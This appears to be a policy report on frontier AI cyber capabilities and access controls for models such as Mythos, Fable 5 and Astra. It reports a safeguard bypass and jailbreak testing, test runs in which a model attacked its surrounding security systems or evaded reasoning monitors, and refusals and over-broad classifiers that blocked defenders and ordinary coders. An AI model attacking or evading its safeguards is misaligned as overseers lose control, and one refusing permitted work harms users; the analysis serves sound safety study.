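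XBOW, a security-testing company with early access, thought Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at both finding and exploiting flaws. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) calls it "a major advance", especially when it can read a program's source code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Mythos Preview clearly beat GPT-5.5 in XBOW's tests on websites when both models had to reason from the code alone. SecurityWeek reports that XBOW found the model's judgement mixed, partly because it tended to exaggerate how much a flaw mattered in practice.

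### Results on cURL, Firefox and other real software

The critics' favourite example became a Mythos scan of cURL, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, received a report listing five "confirmed" security flaws. Fort reports in *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that Stenberg's team found one real security flaw of low severity, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing".

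The results looked very different in Firefox. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and credited 271 of them to Mythos.

The state of each program before the scan explains part of the contrast. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more flaws in cURL, and Stenberg accepted that those may have been easier to find. cURL also does far less than a browser, so there are fewer places where flaws can occur. Firefox is larger and more complicated, but other models had searched it too. Before Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 had produced 112 reports, all of them real flaws. That makes the 271 more impressive, though nobody has published how much computation or staff time went into each search.

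AISLE prefers to count publicly credited flaws. In the OpenSSL release of 7 April, the developers credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. In FreeBSD, each company had three credited flaws. These counts show that AISLE's system finds serious flaws without Mythos, but not that it's as good at finding them, because they don't account for how hard each company looked or for the thousands of findings Anthropic hadn't yet disclosed.

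Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* looked at 21 organisations and found a very large rise in reported flaws when Mythos Preview appeared. But Epoch AI thinks it is unclear how much better the model is at finding flaws than earlier models. Companies that join a programme to look for flaws will probably find more of them with any decent model. An experiment could settle the question by running Mythos Preview and several cheaper models in the same scaffolds, with the same budget, on programs whose flaws nobody has yet found.

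The nearest published test is Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026). It tested for a different kind of flaw, which lets a website's user open someone else's records. Mythos, in an unspecified version, found 20 of the 144 real flaws, or 13.9%. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, found 16.0%, and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%. About 80% of Mythos's reports were correct, which was better than most models.

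Semgrep could run Mythos only inside an Anthropic security product designed to look for many kinds of flaw at once, and it graded Mythos's answers by a different method from the other models' answers, so it wouldn't be fair to conclude that Mythos was worse than GLM. Semgrep's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in three scaffolds is more useful. The share of flaws the model found varied by a factor of 6.5 across the scaffolds, a larger difference than Semgrep saw between any two models in its main comparison. The best of the three may well have been Semgrep's own product, which Semgrep describes as a large improvement over the bare models.

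### Checking which reports are real

After AISLE published its first results, a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models it had tested the corrected version of the FreeBSD function. The model still reported a flaw. Fort then repeated the test with seven models, running six of them three times and one once. In 13 of the 19 runs, the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. All eight models had found the original flaw, but most would apparently have reported one whether or not it was there.

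False alarms matter so much because most code is sound. In this invented example, a program has 10,000 functions, and five of them contain a serious flaw. A model examines every function, finds all five flaws and wrongly flags 30% of the sound functions:

| | Number of functions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 5 | 5 |
| Sound | 9,995 | about 3,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 3,000 |

The model has found every flaw, but only about one report in 600 is real. At half an hour per report, someone would need about 1,500 hours to check them all, which is most of a working year. More generally, if a share π of functions is flawed, the model flags a share s of the flawed ones and a share f of the sound ones, the share of reports that are real is

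πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

For half the reports in the example to be real, f would have to fall from 30% to about 0.05%, or one sound function wrongly flagged in every 2,000.

Running the model several times may not remove most of the false alarms, because a model can repeat the same error. Three of AISLE's models made the same false claim about the corrected FreeBSD function in all three runs. If the errors were independent, requiring three flags in a row would cut the false alarms from 3,000 to about 270.

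A scaffold can do better by putting a different question to the model or running a test. Suppose a second stage rejects 99% of the false alarms but also loses one of the five real flaws. A person would then have 34 reports to read, four of them real. AISLE's scanner gives some idea of what such a stage can do. Outside the scanner, GPT-OSS-20b reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD function in all three runs. Inside it, the model didn't report that flaw in any of three runs on the corrected file, and it still found the real flaw in two of three runs on the original. The scanner made the model's reports more trustworthy but the model slightly less sensitive to real flaws. With only three runs on each file, these results are suggestive rather than reliable measurements.

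An error detector can do most of the checking for flaws in how a program handles memory while the program runs. Carlini and colleagues credit this kind of tool for all 112 of Opus 4.6's Firefox reports being real. An attacker or defender with a weaker model can use the same free detector if the model can write an input that triggers it.

A flaw like the one in Botan, where the program trusts a certificate that it shouldn't, has no equally simple test, because someone has to understand what the program is supposed to do. An error detector also can't determine whether a real flaw is serious. Mythos Preview contributes something to judging severity, since professional reviewers agreed exactly with its ratings in 89% of the 198 reports they examined.

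Mythos Preview still needed people to check its findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic collected 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 90.8% of them. No one outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. The confirmation rate among those could well be lower, because Anthropic sends the findings it considers most severe for review first.

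### Turning a flaw into a working exploit

The strongest evidence that Mythos Preview itself is special concerns its ability to write exploits. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested how well models could exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It gave each model the flawed code and the official correction, so the model didn't have to find the flaw itself. Automatic tests recorded how far each model got, from reaching the flawed code to running any code it chose despite V8's defences.

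Lee and Brumley ran every model in the same plain scaffold for up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They repeated the test with extra prompts during the attempt, and again with each developer's own coding agent, if the developer had one. In the plain scaffold, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, while none of the eight public models achieved it on any. With OpenAI's agent, GPT-5.5 succeeded on one flaw.

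The better scaffold therefore took GPT-5.5 from zero to one, while Mythos Preview reached 18 without it. The public models could usually reach the flawed code and often make it crash, but they failed when they had to turn a crash into control.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives slightly later figures. Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 flaws, counting the runs with extra prompts. One other model had succeeded on two, using its developer's scaffold. Anthropic, where Cheng and colleagues work, tested its own models, but Lee and Brumley checked the results.

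Mythos Preview also outperformed other models on other tests, by varying margins. On ExploitGym, a collection of 898 known flaws, it exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. Testers had switched off some of the usual defences and limited each attempt to two hours. The gap was smaller when the task was to steal simulated money through flaws in smart contracts (programs that control funds on a blockchain). Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model Anthropic tested.

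In an earlier Anthropic test, the gap widened as the work got harder. The company ran its models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash each run caused. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest grades, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. In the most severe grade, which means complete control of the program, Mythos Preview caused ten and Opus 4.6 caused none. An evaluation that counted only crashes would have made the new model look like a moderate improvement.

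Nobody has yet shown that a weaker model with a specialised scaffold can close this gap. AISLE asked the small models it tested to describe how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Several gave plausible answers, but none proposed the method Mythos Preview had used to get past the main obstacle, and AISLE didn't have them build or run an exploit. Vidoc didn't attempt exploitation either. Fort accepts that exploitation may depend more on having the best model.

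Still, ExploitBench doesn't rule out a better scaffold, because it used only general-purpose ones. Experts could write one for V8, with prepared steps for the parts where public models get stuck, much as Riegler and colleagues did for their tiny model and planted flaws. The 300-turn limit may also hold some models back, since recent models made good use of much larger budgets in AISI's hacking tests. On this evidence, most of the exploit-building capability is in the model, at least with the scaffolds people had tried by May 2026.

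### Whether the gate was pointless

The strongest argument that the gate was pointless rests on GPT-5.5 rather than on AISLE's small models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and AISI found the two comparable on its cyber tests. Withholding a model seems to achieve very little if a rival sells an equally capable one.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* replies that such tests mostly measure the wrong thing. They involve breaking into simulated networks, solving security puzzles or working with known flaws, while Anthropic was worried about a model that could discover new flaws and turn them into exploits. On ExploitBench, which tests the second of those skills, the two models' scores were far apart.

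This answers only part of the objection. Many attackers can use stolen passwords, old software and careless settings instead of a new browser flaw, and AISI's simulated networks test the ability to exploit such weaknesses. For someone attacking a poorly defended company, GPT-5.5 may have been about as useful as Mythos Preview, and it was much cheaper to run. OpenAI's safeguards would have mattered more to that attacker than Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

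A criminal group that can already write exploits may only need help finding flaws, and AISLE's results suggest that a cheap model with a good scaffold can provide some of that help. The gate therefore does more to stop people who can't write exploits themselves, like the Anthropic engineers with no security training.

Even a low success rate can be dangerous when an attacker has many flaws to try. An attacker with 500 serious flaws could exploit about 220 of them at Mythos Preview's success rate on ExploitBench (18 out of 41), and about 12 at the rate of GPT-5.5 with its own agent (one out of 41). These estimates are rough, because a single success is too few to give a reliable rate and other flaws may be easier or harder to exploit than those in V8. But 12 working exploits could do a lot of damage, so the gate would probably reduce the number of attacks but not prevent them altogether.

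AISLE's argument also supports the gate in one respect. Fort argues that defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws and rarely need to build a full exploit. If public models with good scaffolds can already do this defensive work, most defenders lose little when Mythos Preview is withheld, while attackers are denied its help with building exploits, which public models do badly.

Publishing a fix for a flaw creates a risk, because anyone can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong, and users who haven't updated are still exposed. ExploitBench gives models the same information. A large wave of fixes, like the one in Firefox, therefore gives a model that can write exploits many flaws to work from. It makes sense to keep such a model away from attackers while the fixes are reaching users, even if cheaper models found many of the flaws.

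Cheng and colleagues don't mention AISLE or the other critics, but their post of 22 May is the closest Anthropic has come to answering them. They say the model's ability to develop flaws into complete attacks concerned them most and was one of the main reasons for the limited release. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appeared, because AISLE's evidence is mostly about finding flaws, while Anthropic's best evidence is about exploiting them. Anthropic contributed to the confusion by presenting both abilities together in its April announcement and giving a lot of attention to the number and age of the flaws found.

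### How much time the gate bought

Anthropic could only delay other people's access to this level of capability. AISI expected other models with comparable abilities to follow before long. Cheng and colleagues expected them to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, that is, between late November 2026 and late May 2027.

The delay probably varied by ability. There was almost no delay for finding common flaws, because public models could already do it. The delay for attacking poorly defended networks was a few weeks at most, until GPT-5.5 came out. Public models were still far behind at exploiting well-defended software when Lee and Brumley published their results in mid-May, more than five weeks after the announcement. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, so Anthropic's lead over its strongest rival probably lasted less than five months.

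Whether the time helped depends on how many flaws defenders fixed. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports to the maintainers of open-source projects. The maintainers had acknowledged 1,451, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects' code, about 6% of the reports after six and a half weeks. The 97 must leave out at least some of the fixes Glasswing partners made to their own products, because Firefox alone had 271.

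Anthropic attributes much of the delay to a shortage of people who can check the findings. A few more months of restricted access wouldn't help much if nobody had time to read the reports, and a cheaper model that found more possible flaws would add to the queue. Paying for reviewers and developers' time might have protected more software per dollar than paying for more searches. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

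Anthropic's disclosure rules also limited the time available. For flaws it had described only in outline, it promised to publish the details within 135 days of reporting them. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, that meant by 20 August. The deadline gives developers a reason to hurry, but it comes well before the date when Anthropic estimated similar models would be widely available.

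Restricting the model also left most defenders without it. Small projects and companies outside Glasswing had to use public models, and could face an attacker with a better one. Fort adds that the US government later ordered Anthropic to suspend access for non-US nationals, which cut off some defenders who had come to rely on it.

Nobody can say how many attacks the gate prevented, because we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The clearest benefit is the Firefox fixes, which came as much from giving the model to defenders as from keeping it from others. By June, Anthropic had moved to a different arrangement for the successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with safeguards that depend on who the customer is.

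## Releasing one model with different safeguards for different customers

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has classifiers that block most work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights, but Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards and offered it only to vetted defenders. OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra, even though it had rated the model Critical.

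This approach has an advantage over a gate that depends only on testing the model, because every request to Fable 5 passes through Anthropic's classifiers, whatever scaffold the customer uses. Even requests from a much better scaffold would have to get past them. But the dangerous capability remains in the weights, so the public's protection depends on the safeguards around the model.

### What Fable 5 blocks

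Anthropic built new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (collecting Fable 5's answers to train a rival model). When a classifier flags a request in the chat apps, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. API customers get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to have another model answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a further classifier for work on building frontier AI models.

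The cyber safeguard has two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. Anthropic trained the system mainly on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it thinks these make widespread abuse possible. Anthropic also designed the system to block work that could help either attackers or defenders.

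The system card's results for the models without safeguards show how much a user loses when Opus 4.8 takes over.

| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Crash an open-source program, with no hint about the flaw | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Complete the steps of exploiting known flaws in V8 | 40% | 69% | 78% |
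| Write a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

Switching to Opus 4.8 barely hinders a defender who wants to reproduce a known flaw, but it removes almost all of the capability someone would need to get a working exploit for Firefox. The switch therefore protects most against exploit writing, the ability that worried Anthropic most in Mythos Preview.

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does, but this is true only when the classifiers work. On the V8 test, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often been working for some time before the safeguards stopped it. In other tests, the safeguards blocked Fable 5 instead of passing the task to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 made no progress. This suggests that those early turns were of little use to an attacker, but nobody in those tests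 was trying to evade the safeguards.

Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of biology requests related to weapons. Fable 5 now passes most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. One reason was an exercise in which six teams used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams of general microbiologists did better than all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. Six teams are too few to establish much, but the result suggests the model can sometimes make up for missing expertise. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 remained below its threshold for help with novel weapons, but acknowledged that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

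The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* (2026) objects that this average doesn't show whose work they interrupt. If the safeguards trigger in 4% of all sessions and security researchers account for 3% of sessions, they could interrupt all of the researchers' sessions and only about 1% of everyone else's.

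Anthropic also initially planned to limit some help with frontier AI development without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, recounts that after strong criticism the company replaced this within 48 hours with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Hidden limits would have made outside testing much less reliable, because a tester who got a weak answer couldn't have known whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had limited it.

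### Who gets Mythos 5

At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview, such as the partners in Project Glasswing. The new model was comparable or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. Anthropic planned to add partners in consultation with the US government, and then open a trusted access scheme that other security organisations could apply to join. The announcement lists the kinds of organisation Anthropic wanted, mainly cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but doesn't specify what an applicant would have to prove.

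The company planned a separate scheme that would give biologists a version of the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. This is more precise than a single list of trusted customers, because a virologist has no obvious need for a model that writes browser exploits.

Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program for security work that could be used for good or harm. A defender who can't use Mythos 5 may therefore still get fewer restrictions on a weaker model.

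Anthropic added all this protection to Mythos 5 because of its test results, even though it had placed the model in Tier 1, the lower of the two cyber risk tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known techniques but still needs people for large operations, while a Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic also says that once it has the safeguards needed to keep risks low, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less.

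This is sensible if the safeguards are as good as the company thinks. But if they later fail, the company will want to know exactly what the model can do, and it may have studied that less carefully.

The safeguards also don't stop someone who steals the weights from using the model's full capabilities. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by theft, but it doesn't believe such states are making this a priority. Both versions share one set of weights, so the public version is no safer from theft than the restricted one.

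### Why the US government suspended both versions

Three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to do this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

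Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It knew which organisations had Mythos 5, but a vetted American company may employ foreign engineers. A developer can apply an access rule only as precisely as it can check users' identities, so here a rule about foreigners also cut off American defenders.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

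Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small failure would be unlikely to expose anything dangerous. This margin resembles the safety buffer on a capability test, except that it causes more of customers' requests to be refused. Anthropic says the Amazon technique unblocked only requests within this margin, which would mean the bypass gave an attacker nothing new.

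The government hasn't published its own assessment, and its letter gave no details of its concern. IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026) reprints Anthropic's complaint that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Officials may have worried less about these particular flaws than about how soon someone got past safeguards that Anthropic had called strong enough for a public release.

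The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, about 18 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained about the first version's restrictions. Ordinary programmers now face more refusals because the classifier is meant to stop Fable 5 from doing something that, on Anthropic's own evidence, Haiku 4.5 will do.

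### How OpenAI released a model above its Critical threshold

OpenAI had stronger evidence of danger for Astra than Anthropic had published for Mythos 5. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but some of the vulnerabilities in that benchmark might have appeared in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In expert-led work, it also turned unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system into working attacks.

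OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. This didn't conflict with the Preparedness Framework, because neither of its thresholds bans release. At both levels, the company requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm, and a board committee oversees the leadership's decision on whether they do.

The framework doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number or specify safeguards for Critical models, so the people who wanted to release Astra could largely decide for themselves what was enough. They did delay parts of its development, and OpenAI limited who could use the most dangerous functions.

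Ordinary customers got Astra with its full set of cyber safeguards. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through a scheme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI ran its new V8 test with Daybreak Blue's permissions, so the results describe what a trusted customer could achieve rather than a member of the public.

The company also divides ordinary customers by risk. For accounts it considers higher-risk, it trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests, and it checks more of the surrounding conversation for misuse.

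| Customer | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5, with flagged requests refused or passed to Opus 4.8 | Astra with refusals, classifiers and monitoring |
| Higher-risk accounts | No separate version announced | Astra with broader refusals and wider monitoring |
| Vetted defenders | Mythos 5 | Advanced cyber access for testers, then Daybreak Blue |
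| Vetted biologists | Planned version without biology safeguards | No separate version announced |

OpenAI's main figure on misuse comes from its own jailbreak tests, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement but would be poor protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time.

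OpenAI puts classifiers behind these refusals and investigates accounts. Suppose the classifiers stop nine in ten of the requests that the model fails to refuse, and the company bans an account after five blocked requests. (Both figures are invented.) About 0.85% of requests then get through. The chance that an account succeeds before it is banned is

1 − (1 − 0.0085)^5 ≈ 4%,

so an attacker would need about 24 accounts for one success. If opening an account takes only an email address, 24 accounts are a minor nuisance. If each one needs a verified identity, they are a serious obstacle. The identity check therefore matters as much as the classifier in this example, yet OpenAI's September announcements say little about how it verifies customers.

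OpenAI also had to guard against Astra doing harm without a malicious user. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The tests ran without production safeguards, so they measured the models' own behaviour. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try. OpenAI relies partly on that reasoning to detect unauthorised actions, so one of its safeguards became less dependable as the model improved.

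Anthropic restricted a model it had placed below its higher cyber threshold, and OpenAI released one it had placed above its highest. In both cases, the decision depended on whether the company trusted its safeguards. C(m, s, b, t) can now be far above T, as long as the safeguards keep the dangerous settings out of R, the set users can reach. A threshold used this way sets a standard for classifiers, account checks and request routing, and if those fail, a correct judgement about the model's capability won't protect anyone.

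### What testers found about the safeguards

Testers distinguish between narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one kind of behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range. Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in Fable 5, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Other outside organisations also failed to find one for long tasks, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Fable 5 complied with none of one partner's single harmful requests, even when the partner combined them with 30 publicly known techniques.

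These results are strong evidence that casual misuse is difficult, but weaker evidence that an organised group would fail. When testers find nothing in 1,000 hours, the upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence, is about three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. Ten people working full time would put in 333 hours in less than a week. The calculation assumes that every hour of testing is equally useful, which AISI's quick progress makes doubtful. A few skilled people may learn more in a week than many less experienced people do in a month.

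The Amazon finding is consistent with these results, because Anthropic had ruled out only a known universal jailbreak and expected people to find narrow ones. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their view carries some weight because the same department had imposed the export controls, though the wording is Anthropic's.

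Outsiders have less evidence about Astra's safeguards. OpenAI says it used outside testers to look for jailbreaks and fixed what they found, but its release announcements give no figures for how often those testers succeeded or how long they tried. AISI's impressive results with Astra on a hardened network don't show how well the cyber safeguards work, because AISI had switched them off.

Developers and governments also had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system.

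The Amazon bypass would presumably score low for what it added, since weaker models could do the same. If officials had accepted that measure in June, they might have asked for a fix without stopping the whole service. But the same jailbreak would score lower as free models improved, even if it helped an attacker do just as much damage. A capability threshold measured against existing tools has the same problem. A developer should therefore record what the jailbreak makes possible as well as how much it adds.

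### Why defenders object

CNA reported on 22 July 2026 that Hugging Face had wanted to analyse data from a break-in that month, but leading American models declined because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. His company's business depends on open models, which gave him a commercial reason to conclude this, but the refusals had still hindered his staff when they most needed help. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, argued more generally that safeguards that stop legitimate defenders give attackers an advantage if the attackers can use capable models elsewhere.

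OpenAI responded by bringing Hugging Face into its trusted access programme and helping its teams use OpenAI's models to improve their defences. This solved the problem for Hugging Face, but only after it had turned to another model, and a less prominent company might not get such a quick response. A defender needs access within hours of discovering an attack, so a scheme that takes weeks to approve an application mainly helps companies that apply beforehand.

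CNA reports that some analysts warned against using the incident to loosen American safeguards. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, accepted that the restrictions were creating an opening for competitors, but said "the answer is not simply to remove them". He wanted companies to replace the same refusals for everyone with what he called "controlled capability allocation". CNA also reports that attackers have already tricked models by claiming to do defensive work. A developer therefore can't just accept a user's stated purpose.

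Another invented example shows why an identity check helps. Suppose 10,000 people ask for help with an attack program, and 100 of them are attackers whose requests look exactly like everyone else's. If the developer relies on a classifier that reads only the requests, it must either help all 100 attackers or turn away all 9,900 honest people. If it instead vets people and approves 60% of the honest ones and 1% of the attackers, it can help 5,940 honest people while letting through one attacker. But it still turns away 3,960 honest people, including some who didn't expect to need access until they were attacked.

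Olejnik's argument is strongest for analysis like Hugging Face's. GLM-5.2 was good enough for that work, and attackers can download it too, so the American models' refusals did very little to hinder them. The argument is weaker for writing exploits, because Mythos 5 wrote working Firefox exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8, and studying a break-in rarely requires a new browser exploit. Developers could loosen their rules on analysing attacks and finding flaws while keeping strict rules on exploitation.

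Anthropic took a step in this direction in September. Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, still blocks risky work that could help either attackers or defenders, but allows some searching for vulnerabilities.

### Proposals for graded access

The simplest proposals extend what the companies already do. A developer could vary access by task as well as by customer, as Anthropic planned to do for biologists. It could also approve security teams in advance and keep staff available to give them temporary access during an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic both have teams that handle jailbreak reports around the clock, and a similar service for defenders would have suited Hugging Face better than an ordinary application for access.

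Constellation Research is more concerned about who makes these decisions. It thinks the companies have serious reasons for restricting access, but worries about letting them classify requests, choose trusted customers and limit capabilities in private. It recommends that customers ask which model answered each request, which safeguard intervened and whether they can appeal. This information would help security teams recognise when a task failed because of a refusal rather than a weak model.

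Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would give the decisions to regulators or an independent standards body. They propose three tiers. Anyone could use deliberately limited systems for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses could use stronger systems, with identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations with a legitimate need could use frontier systems, and the provider would log their use and could withdraw access.

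The regulator would judge each system by its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people will use it, and its purpose and safety record. It would then assign the strictest tier that any of these warrants, so a company couldn't get a powerful system into the open tier by calling it educational.

Putting a whole system into one tier works badly for a model like Fable 5. Its reasoning and coding ability would seem to put it in the frontier tier, so everyone using it to write reports or ordinary software would need vetting. Anthropic's arrangement avoids this by restricting only certain kinds of work. A regulator could achieve the same result by classifying Fable 5 with its safeguards as a separate, less capable system, but the regulator would have to test the safeguards thoroughly and repeat the tests whenever Anthropic changed them.

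Toh and Jain account for more than the model. Their scale of autonomy runs from systems that only answer direct prompts to ones that can acquire resources or create other agents. The higher levels push a system towards the frontier tier even if its capability scores are moderate. But a customer can change the level by writing a scaffold. A model that only answers questions when the regulator classifies it may, a month later, be running for days with a terminal and a set of passwords.

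The developer of a hosted model can often detect this change because the model's tool calls pass through the developer's servers. OpenAI already monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever it is used with tools. A graded scheme could use the same information to require more vetting when a customer gives the model more autonomy, and the regulator would not have to predict every scaffold.

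## Open-weight models, whose developers cannot withdraw access or enforce safeguards

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, a model trained to find security flaws through practice on cyber tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. This arrangement was similar to the trusted access that Anthropic and OpenAI offer, but was due to last only two weeks. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

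Anyone who downloads the weights can run them on their own machines, so no request passes through the developer's classifiers or account checks. In the earlier notation, R now includes every scaffold, budget and set of tools that the user can find or afford. The user can also retrain the model, so m is no longer fixed. To keep an open-weight model below the threshold, the developer would need

C(m*, s, b, t) ≤ T for every (s, b, t) in R and every m* that someone could make by retraining m.

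The developer also can't recall the weights if the original test turns out to be wrong. If a later scaffold takes a hosted model past the threshold, its developer can still add a safeguard or withdraw the model. With open weights, the original test result has to stay correct for as long as people keep copies.

The model's own tendency to refuse is the only safeguard that comes with the weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak, but never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't mention a malicious purpose. Users who run the model themselves can also remove its refusals, for example through abliteration, which alters the weights to suppress them.

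### How far open models trail closed ones

A gate on a closed model can still delay access to its capabilities until someone publishes equally capable weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates the length of that delay. For each open model, AISI looked for a closed model that performed about as well and compared their release dates. It tested models on 70 short tasks, allowing five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network.

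| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It did little to tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The short-task comparisons gave the same result when AISI allowed 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, so the small token budget doesn't seem to explain it.

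AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. But Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 showed about as much technical skill as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on short tasks, but it completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. It often completed the reconnaissance or the first break-in but failed to build on it.

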